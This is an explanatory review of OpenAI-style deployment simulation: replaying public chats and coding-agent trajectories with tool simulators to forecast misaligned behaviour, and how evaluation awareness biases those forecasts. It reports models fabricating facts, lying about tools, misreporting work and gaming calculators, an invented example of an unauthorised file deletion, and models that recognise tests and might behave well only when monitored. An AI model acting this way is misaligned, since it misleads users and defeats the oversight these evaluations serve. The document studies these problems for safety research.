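WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (*p* = 0.0025). Predictions based on private data got the direction of change right in 20 of 27 cases (74%), though on a narrower set of failures.

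Sheahan and Carroll ran a larger version of the test, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Across five models and 19 kinds of failure, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. The forecasts and measured rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, well below the 0.91 that Williams and colleagues report for private data on a slightly different set of models and failures. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models separately for each failure, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. So the replay picks up some differences between models, as it did with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

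### Failures that depend on tools and long tasks

Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors were about 37 times as large for six failures as for the others. They consider these six the most connected to *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The six are fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresented work, lying about tools, calculator hacking and false claims of background work.

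This figure can't describe a typical case. If it did, the six would average at least 37×, because an error is never less than 1×. But Sheahan and Carroll report an average of only 3.6× for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour they tracked, including these six. The 37 probably comes from a few very large errors that count for less in the 3.6× average. In a separate comparison based on negative log-likelihood, forecasts for the six were also significantly worse.

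The weakness is serious because it affects the four most common of the 20 failures in GPT-5.4's production traffic: fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. Forecasts from WildChat are better for disallowed content, which users encountered far less often.

Old chats would be a poor basis for forecasts here because few of them give the model a long task that it could claim to have finished. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The production rates also came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much rarer than in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so forecasts for Codex from WildChat would presumably be even less accurate.

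### Grading without the reasoning

Outside auditors usually have to grade answers without the model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues found that hiding it raised the average WildChat error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), but the test covered few failures and models, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

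Sheahan and Carroll's figures for the same comparison are 3.6× and 4.0×. They say some of their numbers differ from the paper's because they included more models. If that fully explains the difference, the average error for o3 and GPT-5 must have been around 5× or 6×, about twice the error for the three newer models. An auditor shouldn't assume that an error measured on some models will hold for another, even within one company.

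### Ranking models from four developers

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank models from four developers, and the order closely matched the one from Petri. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The Petri scores came from a chart by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best available measure of alignment. The chart didn't label every model, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred some names from release dates.

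The paper's two explanations for the match have different consequences for auditors. If good behaviour in ordinary chats carries over to high-stakes situations, an inexpensive test on public data also provides some evidence about dangerous failures. If Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, neither ranking provides much evidence about sabotage or deception in a crisis.

The second explanation seems at least as likely, and release dates may account for part of the match whichever explanation is right. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll saw a similar trend in the WildChat results. Any two measures that improve with each generation will tend to put old and new models in the same order, even if they have little else in common. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would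 be a stricter test.

The match with Petri is also evidence that the judge, an OpenAI model, did not strongly favour OpenAI's models over competitors'. It is better evidence of this than the repeat with o3 as judge, because a judge with a strong preference for OpenAI's models should have ranked them higher than Anthropic's Petri ranking did. The match can't rule out a smaller bias that decides close cases, and it doesn't cover the four models that had no Petri score.

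### What outsiders can and can't forecast

A researcher with ordinary paid access to a model can now replay WildChat and get a rough idea of which conversational failures are common. With 100,000 answers, the researcher has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a given failure that occurs at a rate of three in 100,000. Replaying shows how the new model responds, which studies of WildChat's original answers can't do. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, searched 100,000 of the conversations for failures, but the answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

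An outsider's forecasts would probably have a larger error than 2.44×. For OpenAI's own models, Sheahan and Carroll ran the replay with ChatGPT's full set of safety systems. An outsider using the API doesn't have the same system prompt or filters and would have to write new graders. The outsider would also need access to the model before its release, which developers give to few people.

For OpenAI's models, an outsider might get a more accurate forecast by copying the previous model's production rates than by replaying WildChat conversations. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives an average error of about 1.8× by the same geometric calculation, compared with 2.44× for WildChat across three models. But this method works only when a developer publishes its production rates, and it can't predict changes in those rates between models.

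Newer public conversations would help, but each source has problems. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in WildChat's daily traffic late in that period, apparently from activity that wasn't real conversation, and used only the data from before September 2024. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations from five chatbots, but one of its analyses covers about 102,000 from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. *sharetrawl* extends that collection every week and held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026. But people chose to share these conversations publicly, and they may be more likely to share an impressive or funny exchange than a dull or embarrassing one.

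Even a large, recent public collection would need checking against private data. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues don't know whether replaying it predicts the behavior of other companies' models equally well. Anthropic and Google could find out by replaying it with their own models and comparing the results with how often the same behaviors occur in production.

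## Reproducing the tools and systems an agent works with

A forecast can be wrong even when the developer replays the right conversations, because the software around the model may differ from the real product's. Such differences caused most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecast, including the 21× error on calculator hacking. They are a bigger problem for agents, because each action can change what the agent sees next.

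### How the sampling software distorts chat forecasts

OpenAI attributes poor fidelity partly to engineering and partly to tools. The engineering task is to generate the simulated answers with the same software that serves real users. Tools are difficult to reproduce because many of them read or modify things that keep changing, such as web pages and files.

Even in a chat without tools, a simulation needs to reproduce the software around the model, because the model's answer depends on the system prompt, how long the software lets it reason, and how randomly the software picks words. If ChatGPT cut off the model's reasoning after a minute and the simulation didn't, the simulated model would finish more of its tasks, so the forecast would probably underestimate how often the model falsely claims to have finished.

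Williams and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch was the main cause of their fidelity errors, and their figures for GPT-5.1 suggest that its effect varied between types of failure. When they simulated GPT-5.1, apparently on its own past conversations, they found 34.2 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns, compared with 70.4 in production. The rates for hate were almost identical, at 37.9 in simulation and 38.0 in production. A developer therefore couldn't correct such a forecast by multiplying every rate by the same number.

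Missing tools probably don't explain the harassment gap, since a model can insult someone without using any. Removing personal details might have contributed. In deployment, GPT-5.1 answered messages as users wrote them, but in the simulation it answered copies without identifying information. It may respond differently to a complaint about a colleague whose name has been removed.

In April 2026, OpenAI still saw differences when it replayed GPT-5.4's ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Williams and colleagues made their published forecasts before they fixed the sampling software, so the forecasts can't be used to measure how much the fix helped.

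Live tools can return information that didn't exist when the user asked the original question, and better engineering won't solve this problem. If a user asked in January who would win a February election, and the developer replays the question in March, a live web search will return the result. The candidate model can then answer correctly without having to express uncertainty.

### Why agents can't simply repeat the work

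A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and replies. A single coding trajectory can include hundreds of tool calls that inspect and edit files, run programs and send network requests. To repeat the task exactly, the developer would have to restore every file and service to the state it was in at the time, which Williams and colleagues say can be practically impossible.

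If the developer ran the candidate model on live systems instead of reproductions, the failures that a safety forecast counts would do real damage. If an agent leaked confidential data in 10 of every 100,000 tasks, a replay of 120,000 tasks would be expected to cause about 12 real leaks. The danger is real, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

The same difficulty arises outside safety testing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, wanted agents to practise a task before doing it for real. They point out that real tools may charge for each call or limit the number of calls, and that an agent may not be able to undo sending an email, deleting a file or placing an order.

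### A language model in place of the tools

OpenAI uses a *tool simulator*, a language model that generates the output real tools would have returned. For example, when the candidate model calls a tool to delete a file, the simulator returns a message saying the file was deleted, but no actual file is deleted.

Williams and colleagues took the idea from ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). Researchers can use such a simulator to look for dangerous mistakes without building or risking the real tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent tested in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. Of the failures ToolEmu identified, 68.8% held up as real-world risks.

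That result is useful to someone looking for failures, who can read the flagged cases and discard the 31% that are false alarms. It would be a poor basis for forecasting how often failures happen, because the false alarms would inflate the rate and the 68.8% doesn't measure how many real failures the simulation missed.

A simulator given only the conversation must also guess a lot. If the candidate model opens a settings file, the simulator has to make up the contents, and it may invent a server name that contradicts another file. Williams and colleagues therefore gave their simulator the original trajectory, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services.

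### One coding task, step by step

In an invented example, an engineer asks GPT-5.4 why a nightly sales report has stopped arriving, and GPT-5.4 finds a bug in how a program reads dates. The engineer writes, "Fix it and make sure the report will run tonight." GPT-5.4 edits the program, runs the tests and queries a scheduling service to check that the report is in the queue. The request times out, so GPT-5.4 tries again and gets confirmation that it is.

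To simulate GPT-5.5, the developer keeps everything up to the engineer's last message and has GPT-5.5 continue from there. GPT-5.5 begins by opening the program. The simulator can return the program's actual contents because it has a copy of the codebase in a *container*, an isolated environment in which software can run without affecting other systems. The copy matches the version in use at the time, including files the engineer hadn't yet added to the project's version history.

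GPT-5.5 fixes the bug differently from GPT-5.4 and runs the tests. The simulator can still return real results, because it can run the tests in the container on GPT-5.5's edit.

Next, GPT-5.5 queries the scheduling service about the report. The container can't answer the query, but the original trajectory contains the same request, so the simulator returns the same timeout and, on the second attempt, the same confirmation. Reproducing the timeout matters because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A model that gave up after the timeout might tell the engineer that the report was in the queue without having checked.

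GPT-5.5 then tries to make room for the new report by deleting old ones from a shared storage service, which nobody asked it to do and GPT-5.4 never did. The original trajectory therefore contains no reply to copy. The simulator searches the database for examples of how the service replied to deletions in other conversations, and uses its read-only access to see which reports are in the folder. It then replies that the service has deleted 14 files. The real files are untouched, and the grader can count an unauthorised deletion.

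The simulation becomes less reliable from here. The simulator read the folder's current contents, and someone may have added or removed reports since the engineer's conversation. It also has to keep track of the 14 files that are supposed to be gone, because the real service will still show them if GPT-5.5 lists the folder again. If the simulator passed on this listing, GPT-5.5 would see the files still there after an apparently successful deletion, and might try something more drastic.

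Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. This weakness matters for forecasting because a new kind of failure is likely to involve actions the old model didn't take.

### Can a judge spot the simulation?

Williams and colleagues tested their simulator on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' coding work with Codex. They chose this work partly to assess the risks of using new models inside the company, and partly because coding agents are especially hard to simulate. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each trajectory, including its tool calls, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

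A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the shared beginning and both endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated ending about half the time. This judge chose it in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them. Each aid tested on its own seemed to help, and combining them helped more.

OpenAI had reported a similar result in the GPT-5.5 system card, where the original trajectory won 52.5% of the time against the simulated one. The card lists only two aids, the codebase and the original trajectory. Those two may provide most of the benefit, although the comparison is rough. The card's prefixes came partly from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.5, which could have affected the result.

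The rise from 11.6% is good evidence that the aids make the simulation more realistic, because the judge could evidently recognise a crude simulation. The 49.5% is harder to interpret, because this judge could not tell the endings apart but a better one might have.

There are several reasons to doubt this judge. It was based on the same model as the simulator, so it may fail to detect the kinds of mistakes the simulator makes. An engineer who worked on the codebase might see at once that a server name was wrong. The endings also came from different agents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they differed in more than the tools, but the judge still did no better than chance.

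The researchers also used AI agents to tune the instructions of the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately making the simulation more convincing and the judge more discerning. This is a sensible way to improve both, but the simulator may be tuned to this particular judge. Testing the finished simulator with a judge from another company, or with engineers, would show how convincing it is to others.

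An average near 50% can also hide differences. If the judge picked the simulated ending in 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and the two were equally common, the average would be 50% even though the judge was responding to consistent differences in both.

Another limit is that Williams and colleagues used only trajectories for which they had the full state of the code. A developer often won't have that for outside customers, whose files may be on their own computers. Without those files, the simulator lacks one of its most useful aids.

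### Why looking real is not enough

Even a simulation that fooled every judge could give the wrong failure rate. Suppose that tools unexpectedly fail in 2% of an agent's turns. When they do, the agent misreports its work 10% of the time, and otherwise it does so 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.30%

or about 300 cases per 100,000 turns. Now suppose the simulated tools fail in only 0.5% of turns:

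0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15%

The forecast is half the true rate, although no single reply looks wrong. A judge comparing one pair of endings at a time will almost never notice the error, because most real turns, like most simulated ones, don't contain a tool failure.

OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's own Codex work with GPT-5.4, as it had done with chats, and compared the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour with the real ones. The company reports that the simulated rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This test provides stronger evidence than the judge's verdict because it measures what the developer wants to forecast.

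The strength of this check depends on the width of the error bars. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 trajectories, a sample of 120,000 will contain about 12 cases, with a random error of three or four. A simulated count of 18 would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 but could still agree with the real count within the error bars. The check would reliably expose a large error in the estimated rate of a common behaviour, but only a very large error if the behaviour is rare.

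The simulator's task is easiest when GPT-5.4 reruns its own recorded sessions. The model will often repeat its earlier steps, so the simulator can often copy the original tool replies. GPT-5.5 will depart from those steps more often, so the simulator will have to make up more replies. Good agreement between simulated and real behavior for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't guarantee an equally accurate forecast for GPT-5.5.

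For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI relied less on exact rates by running both models through the simulator from the same prefixes and comparing the results. Errors that affect both models equally cancel, as in the chat forecasts. Errors from an agent leaving the recorded path cancel less well because they affect the new model more.

### What outside tests found about simulated tools

Researchers outside OpenAI have measured how well language models predict what a tool will do. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4. They gave each model the current state of a small software system, the code of one tool and a single call to that tool. Each model had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

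When a tool call changed nothing, GPT-5.4 always predicted correctly that the data would stay the same. When a call did change something, its reply matched the real one 75.7% of the time, but its predicted data matched only 22.7% of the time. Letting the model reason first did not affect how often the data matched. GPT-5.4 did much better on calls that made one change than on those that made several, though its accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of changes rose. On a larger set of tests, it predicted the new data correctly for 65% of calls that made one change, 6% of those with five and 24% of those with seven.

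This is worrying because an agent sees only the reply. For GPT-5.4 and three other models, when a call made three or more changes and the model got the new data wrong, its reply was still exactly right at least half the time. The agent would notice nothing wrong until it relied on the data later, and a judge that reads trajectories could miss the error too.

Some of the errors would also change an agent's behaviour straight away. In one test, the tool should have saved three wildlife sightings. GPT-5.4, which was simulating the tool, rejected all three for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid and the tool's code had no rule for rejecting them. An agent that received this reply would try to solve a problem that didn't exist.

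The 22.7% figure probably exaggerates the problem for OpenAI's simulator. The scoring requires an exact match, so a wrong timestamp counts as a complete failure even if the time doesn't matter to the agent. More importantly, the models in this test couldn't run the code they were given, while OpenAI's simulator can run commands in the container and return the real results. The findings apply more directly to outside services, such as the storage service in the example above, because the simulator can't run their code and has to work out the effects of a change itself.

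One remedy is to keep a written record of what has changed. In the Gecko simulator, a language model updates a short summary after every call, recording for instance that a shopping cart now holds two apples instead of three. Gecko then uses that summary to write the next reply. In the invented coding task, the summary would record that the 14 reports were gone.

Zhang and colleagues checked Gecko indirectly. They had a language model judge whether GPT-4o had completed a set of tasks, first with real tools and then with simulated ones. The judge correctly identified 96.7% of the successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It correctly identified 87.5% of the failed runs with either. The loss is fairly small, but mislabelling an extra 5% of harmless turns would be too many errors for a grader used to find misaligned behaviour that occurs in one turn in a thousand.

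Gecko also accepted some calls that a real tool might reject. It caught every call with a formal error, such as a missing value. But it caught only 63% to 71% of calls in which a value had the right format but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expected its stock symbol. When Gecko misses an agent's mistakes, the agent will see fewer error messages in the simulation than in real use, and so have fewer chances to misreport them.

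Practising in Gecko nevertheless improved the agents' later work with the real tools. GPT-4o's overall score on one set of tool-use tests rose from 76.9% to 84.6%. Simulated replies can therefore be accurate enough to help an agent plan, though estimating how often it will misbehave is a more demanding use.

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 sets of safety tests for agents and concluded that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. They also ran 12 models on four of the sets and found no evidence that the model rankings agreed. However, the four sets covered different kinds of risk, so differences in realism may not be the reason.

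Developers could also compare simulated replies with real ones instead of relying on a judge's impression. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using records of 25 successful and 25 failed interactions. The researchers inferred the app's state before each interaction, gave that state to their simulator, and compared its replies with the recorded ones. The simulator, which used code written to imitate the tools, reproduced the structure of the real replies, while a simpler method produced generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes.

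The failed interactions matter most for a safety forecast, because an agent can often correct its request after a specific error but may guess after a vague one. OpenAI could run the same kind of check on its own simulator by hiding a sample of recorded replies and measuring how closely the simulated ones matched, scoring successful calls, errors and calls that changed something separately.

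## Whether the model can tell a simulation from real use

Even with accurate tools, the forecast will be too favourable if the candidate model recognises the simulation and behaves better than it would after release. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test, or says in its reasoning that it is in one. OpenAI found that models suspect a test about as rarely in replayed chats as in real ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in both.

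### How suspicion distorts a forecast

Let *s* be the share of turns in which a model suspects a test, *f* its failure rate in those turns, and *g* its failure rate in the rest. Its overall rate is

*r* = *sf* + (1 − *s*)*g*

Suppose a model makes up a tool result in 300 of every 100,000 turns that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 5% of turns, both in the replay and in real use, the rate is 285 per 100,000 in both and the forecast is right. If it suspects a test in half of the replayed turns but still in 5% of real ones, the forecast falls to 150 per 100,000 while the real rate stays at 285. On a set of tests that it always recognised, the measured rate would be zero.

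A model's suspicion that it is being tested does little harm if it is equally common in real use. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, writes in comments on LessWrong that he doesn't mind if models expect tests all the time, provided they can't distinguish tests from real use.

A developer that knows its model suspects a test still doesn't know whether its forecast of harmful behavior is too low or too high. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers added it. But *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, 2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use and found that models became less deceptive, by 29% in the most affected model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has concluded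 that its actions there have no consequences.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found an odd piece of text during a retrieval task and wrote that it might have been put there as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues summarise the results as an AUROC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for agents' work. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

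Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 746 newer transcripts, including tests from recent system cards. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored highest. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions differ.

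How well a model appears to spot a test also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that using one fixed set for every model could lower the measured score by as much as 0.08. A model that fails to spot a test might therefore succeed if asked a different question.

### Three measures on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's suspicion that it was being tested. They compared the model's real ChatGPT conversations, a replay in which it rewrote answers in its own past conversations, and six groups of ordinary tests.

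For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. For the second, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks for behaviour such as deception or sabotage.

The third measure was *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In one of their examples, a model told not to use code for its calculations considers using it anyway, then obeys because somebody might inspect the record. This is metagaming even though the model behaves well and hasn't decided whether it is in a test.

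| Source of the transcripts | Detector says "test" | Model says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public maths problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
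| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

*Scheming* here means secretly working towards aims that the developer or user would not accept. By the detector's measure, the replay is almost the same as real use, but every group of ordinary tests is at least 18 times as likely to be labelled "test".

The two rarer signs were less common in the replay than in real use. An explicit statement about an alignment test appeared in about 54 of 299,000 real conversations and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. By this measure, the replay aroused less suspicion than real use, though both rates are tiny.

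Nearly all of the 26.80% for scheming comes from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never said that it was in a test, but the detector labelled more than 99% of the transcripts from those eight as tests. GPT-5.2 can evidently recognise a test when asked, even if it didn't mention being in one. It is unknown whether it recognised these tests while doing the work or only when asked.

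Monitors also rated how much metagaming affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 0.05 in the replay and 0.08 in real use, compared with 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests. These averages include conversations with no metagaming, so they partly reflect how common it was.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked a sample of ChatGPT traffic by hand and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of assistant turns. In a sample of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, they confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model could tell what setting it was in.

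### What gives a test away

Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real people wrote the replayed conversations for their own purposes, so the conversations lack most of these features. Some still look like tests, much as some conversations in real use do. When the detector wrongly labelled a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

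In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, explain why such mistakes needn't spoil a measurement by distinguishing suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a student pastes in an exam question, the model may suspect a test both in the replay and in ChatGPT, so the forecast should reflect that suspicion, but a fake-looking file system would arouse suspicion only in the simulation.

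Tool use can make it harder for a model to tell a simulation from real use. In the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper, a reader asked what makes a model mention tests in a simulated deployment. A respondent, apparently one of the researchers, cited tool errors and other surprises, such as a file edited since the model last looked at it. These also occur in real use, and the respondent suggested that they explain why test awareness was lower in replays without a tool simulator than in production.

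If that is right, the low figure isn't purely a sign of realism, because a replay with too few tool errors would arouse too little suspicion. A tool simulator could instead make the model more suspicious than in production if it rejected valid requests or contradicted its own earlier replies in ways that real users' tools don't.

### What similar rates leave open

A model can suspect a test equally often in the replay and in real use, but in different conversations, and this can make the forecast wrong. Suppose one conversation in a hundred gives the model a chance to leak a confidential file, and it leaks the file one time in ten if it believes the conversation is real, but never if it suspects a test. Suppose it also suspects a test in 5% of conversations in both settings. If that 5% includes every conversation with a confidential file in the replay, but none of them in real use, the forecast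 will be zero leaks, while real use will produce 100 in every 100,000 conversations.

This example is deliberately extreme. But the reader who asked about triggers also wanted to know whether the model becomes suspicious mainly in situations that matter for safety, and the reply didn't answer that. Williams and colleagues could check by comparing suspicion within each kind of conversation, especially those where the model could do serious harm.

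Williams and colleagues also compared all three measures only for GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an old model's conversations, so it might notice that it didn't write the earlier answers. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it said it was being tested about as rarely as it did in production, but Williams and colleagues don't report how the detector labelled those replays. Li and colleagues found that, across six models, which model had written a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript appeared. This share hardly changed when the judging model rewrote as many as nine of the last messages.

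In the same experiment, though, models gave real transcripts from their own family an average test score of 0.498 out of 1, and those from other families 0.521. A switch of writer therefore doesn't seem to be a strong sign of a test by itself. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is also smaller than a change of developer. OpenAI could settle the matter by running its detector on the replays it uses for forecasts.

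It is harder to rule out that a model suspects a test without saying so. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats what a model says unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and its ability to recognise tests when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 in replayed chats, those figures are 0.007% and 5.12%. The upper figure isn't a firm limit, since a better question or a more capable model might raise it.

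Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six open-weight models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. A simple measurement of those calculations separated test questions from real chats in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. But a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the internal measurement barely predicted which outputs would show it (the correlation was always below 0.19).

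That result shows how little we can learn from a model not mentioning a test, but it has weaknesses. Few outputs mentioned a test, so there was not much to predict. The internal signal may also partly reflect differences in style between test questions and chats, rather than a belief about being in a test. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, the models mentioned tests more, so the signal does seem to be related to awareness.

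Training can make the problem worse. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no such tests. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% by o3's release, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing the metagaming down. Unwritten metagaming would also affect deployment simulation, because the monitors for explicit statements and metagaming depend on a readable chain of thought.

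Comparing behaviour directly is more informative than comparing suspicion, and the GPT-5.4 forecast allows a rough check. All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, as one would expect if GPT-5.4 behaved better in the simulation. But stated suspicion is far too rare to explain these errors. Graders found it in fewer than three of every 100,000 turns, simulated or real, while the forecast for fabricated facts alone was too low by 195 per 100,000. Unspoken suspicion could have contributed, but the mismatched sampling software is a simpler explanation.

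### More realistic tests for agents

The results for chats may not apply to agents with simulated tools. A judge couldn't distinguish OpenAI's best simulated coding sessions from real ones, but it was choosing between two endings, and the agent doing the work might notice different things. Williams and colleagues list test detection as a measure for these sessions but report no result for it in the text of their paper.

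When an auditor invents the whole environment, models can find the result much less realistic than real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each model a Petri audit of itself and a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%, although GPT-5.5 very rarely mentioned a test during the audits.

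They tried two improvements. In the first, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and copies of the tested model criticise them and pick the most lifelike. This raised the figures to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5. In the second, the tested model runs inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. On a set of coding scenarios, GPT-5.5 chose the audit 0.1% of the time with neither improvement, 3% with the real software alone and 9% with both.

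Unrealistic tasks are only part of the cause. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, so the task was real and only the environment was invented. With either improvement alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 still chose the recreation less than 20% of the time. OpenAI's tool simulator can use the real code and the original session, which should help, but how much is unknown without a test-detection result.

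The more realistic audits also changed which failures appeared. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator about apparent wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests that were part of routine work. Suspicion may not explain these differences, because the more realistic audits were also less blunt and developed more gradually. Making a test more realistic usually changes its content too, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model.

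LURE (2026), by Ivanov and David Africa, stays closer to real use. It replays recorded sessions of agents at work and adds a test request at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues say the result approaches the realism of genuine conversations, and Ivanov calls it indistinguishable from production data. Researchers can use the method to see how a model responds to a temptation that users rarely create. They can't use it to estimate how often that response would occur in production, because they choose the last request themselves.

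Ivanov has also found that tools such as Petri can stop models from mentioning a test without stopping them from recognising it when asked. He warns against improving a test only until the model stops talking about it. But recognising a test doesn't always change how models behave. When he made his own highly realistic alignment test less realistic, the models behaved the same way, though he notes that another study found the opposite.

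### A model that could hide its aims

A stronger objection, which applies even to very realistic tests, is that a model with harmful aims could be capable enough to behave well whenever misbehaving wouldn't serve those aims. Good results in realistic settings would then be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. A finite set of tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one whose good behaviour depends on some feature of the tests. That feature could be any reliable difference between the tests and real use, even a slight one in the mix of prompts or in how messy the conversations are, so the model needn't identify a test with certainty. Making the tests more realistic shrinks these differences, but no developer can show that none remain.

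A model that would misbehave only in rare situations with very high stakes could go undetected even if it didn't notice the simulation. A replay of everyday chats could match production perfectly and still provide no evidence about how the model behaves in those situations.

The objection has less force against the forecasts OpenAI makes. A model doesn't need a hidden plan to insult a user or falsely claim that it ran a search, and these failures occur in conversations that seldom look like tests. OpenAI can also check its forecasts after release. Its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools was nearly exact, so the model did this at a similar rate in the simulation and in real use. A replay can measure ordinary failures accurately even if it doesn't reveal a model's deeper aims.

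That check can't rule out hidden aims, because developers monitor production too. A model that behaved well wherever it expected monitoring would have low failure rates in both the simulation and the monitored traffic, so the forecast would look accurate. Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry that such a model might misbehave where it believes nobody is keeping records. OpenAI's replay leaves out Temporary Chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, so it would miss any difference in behaviour there.

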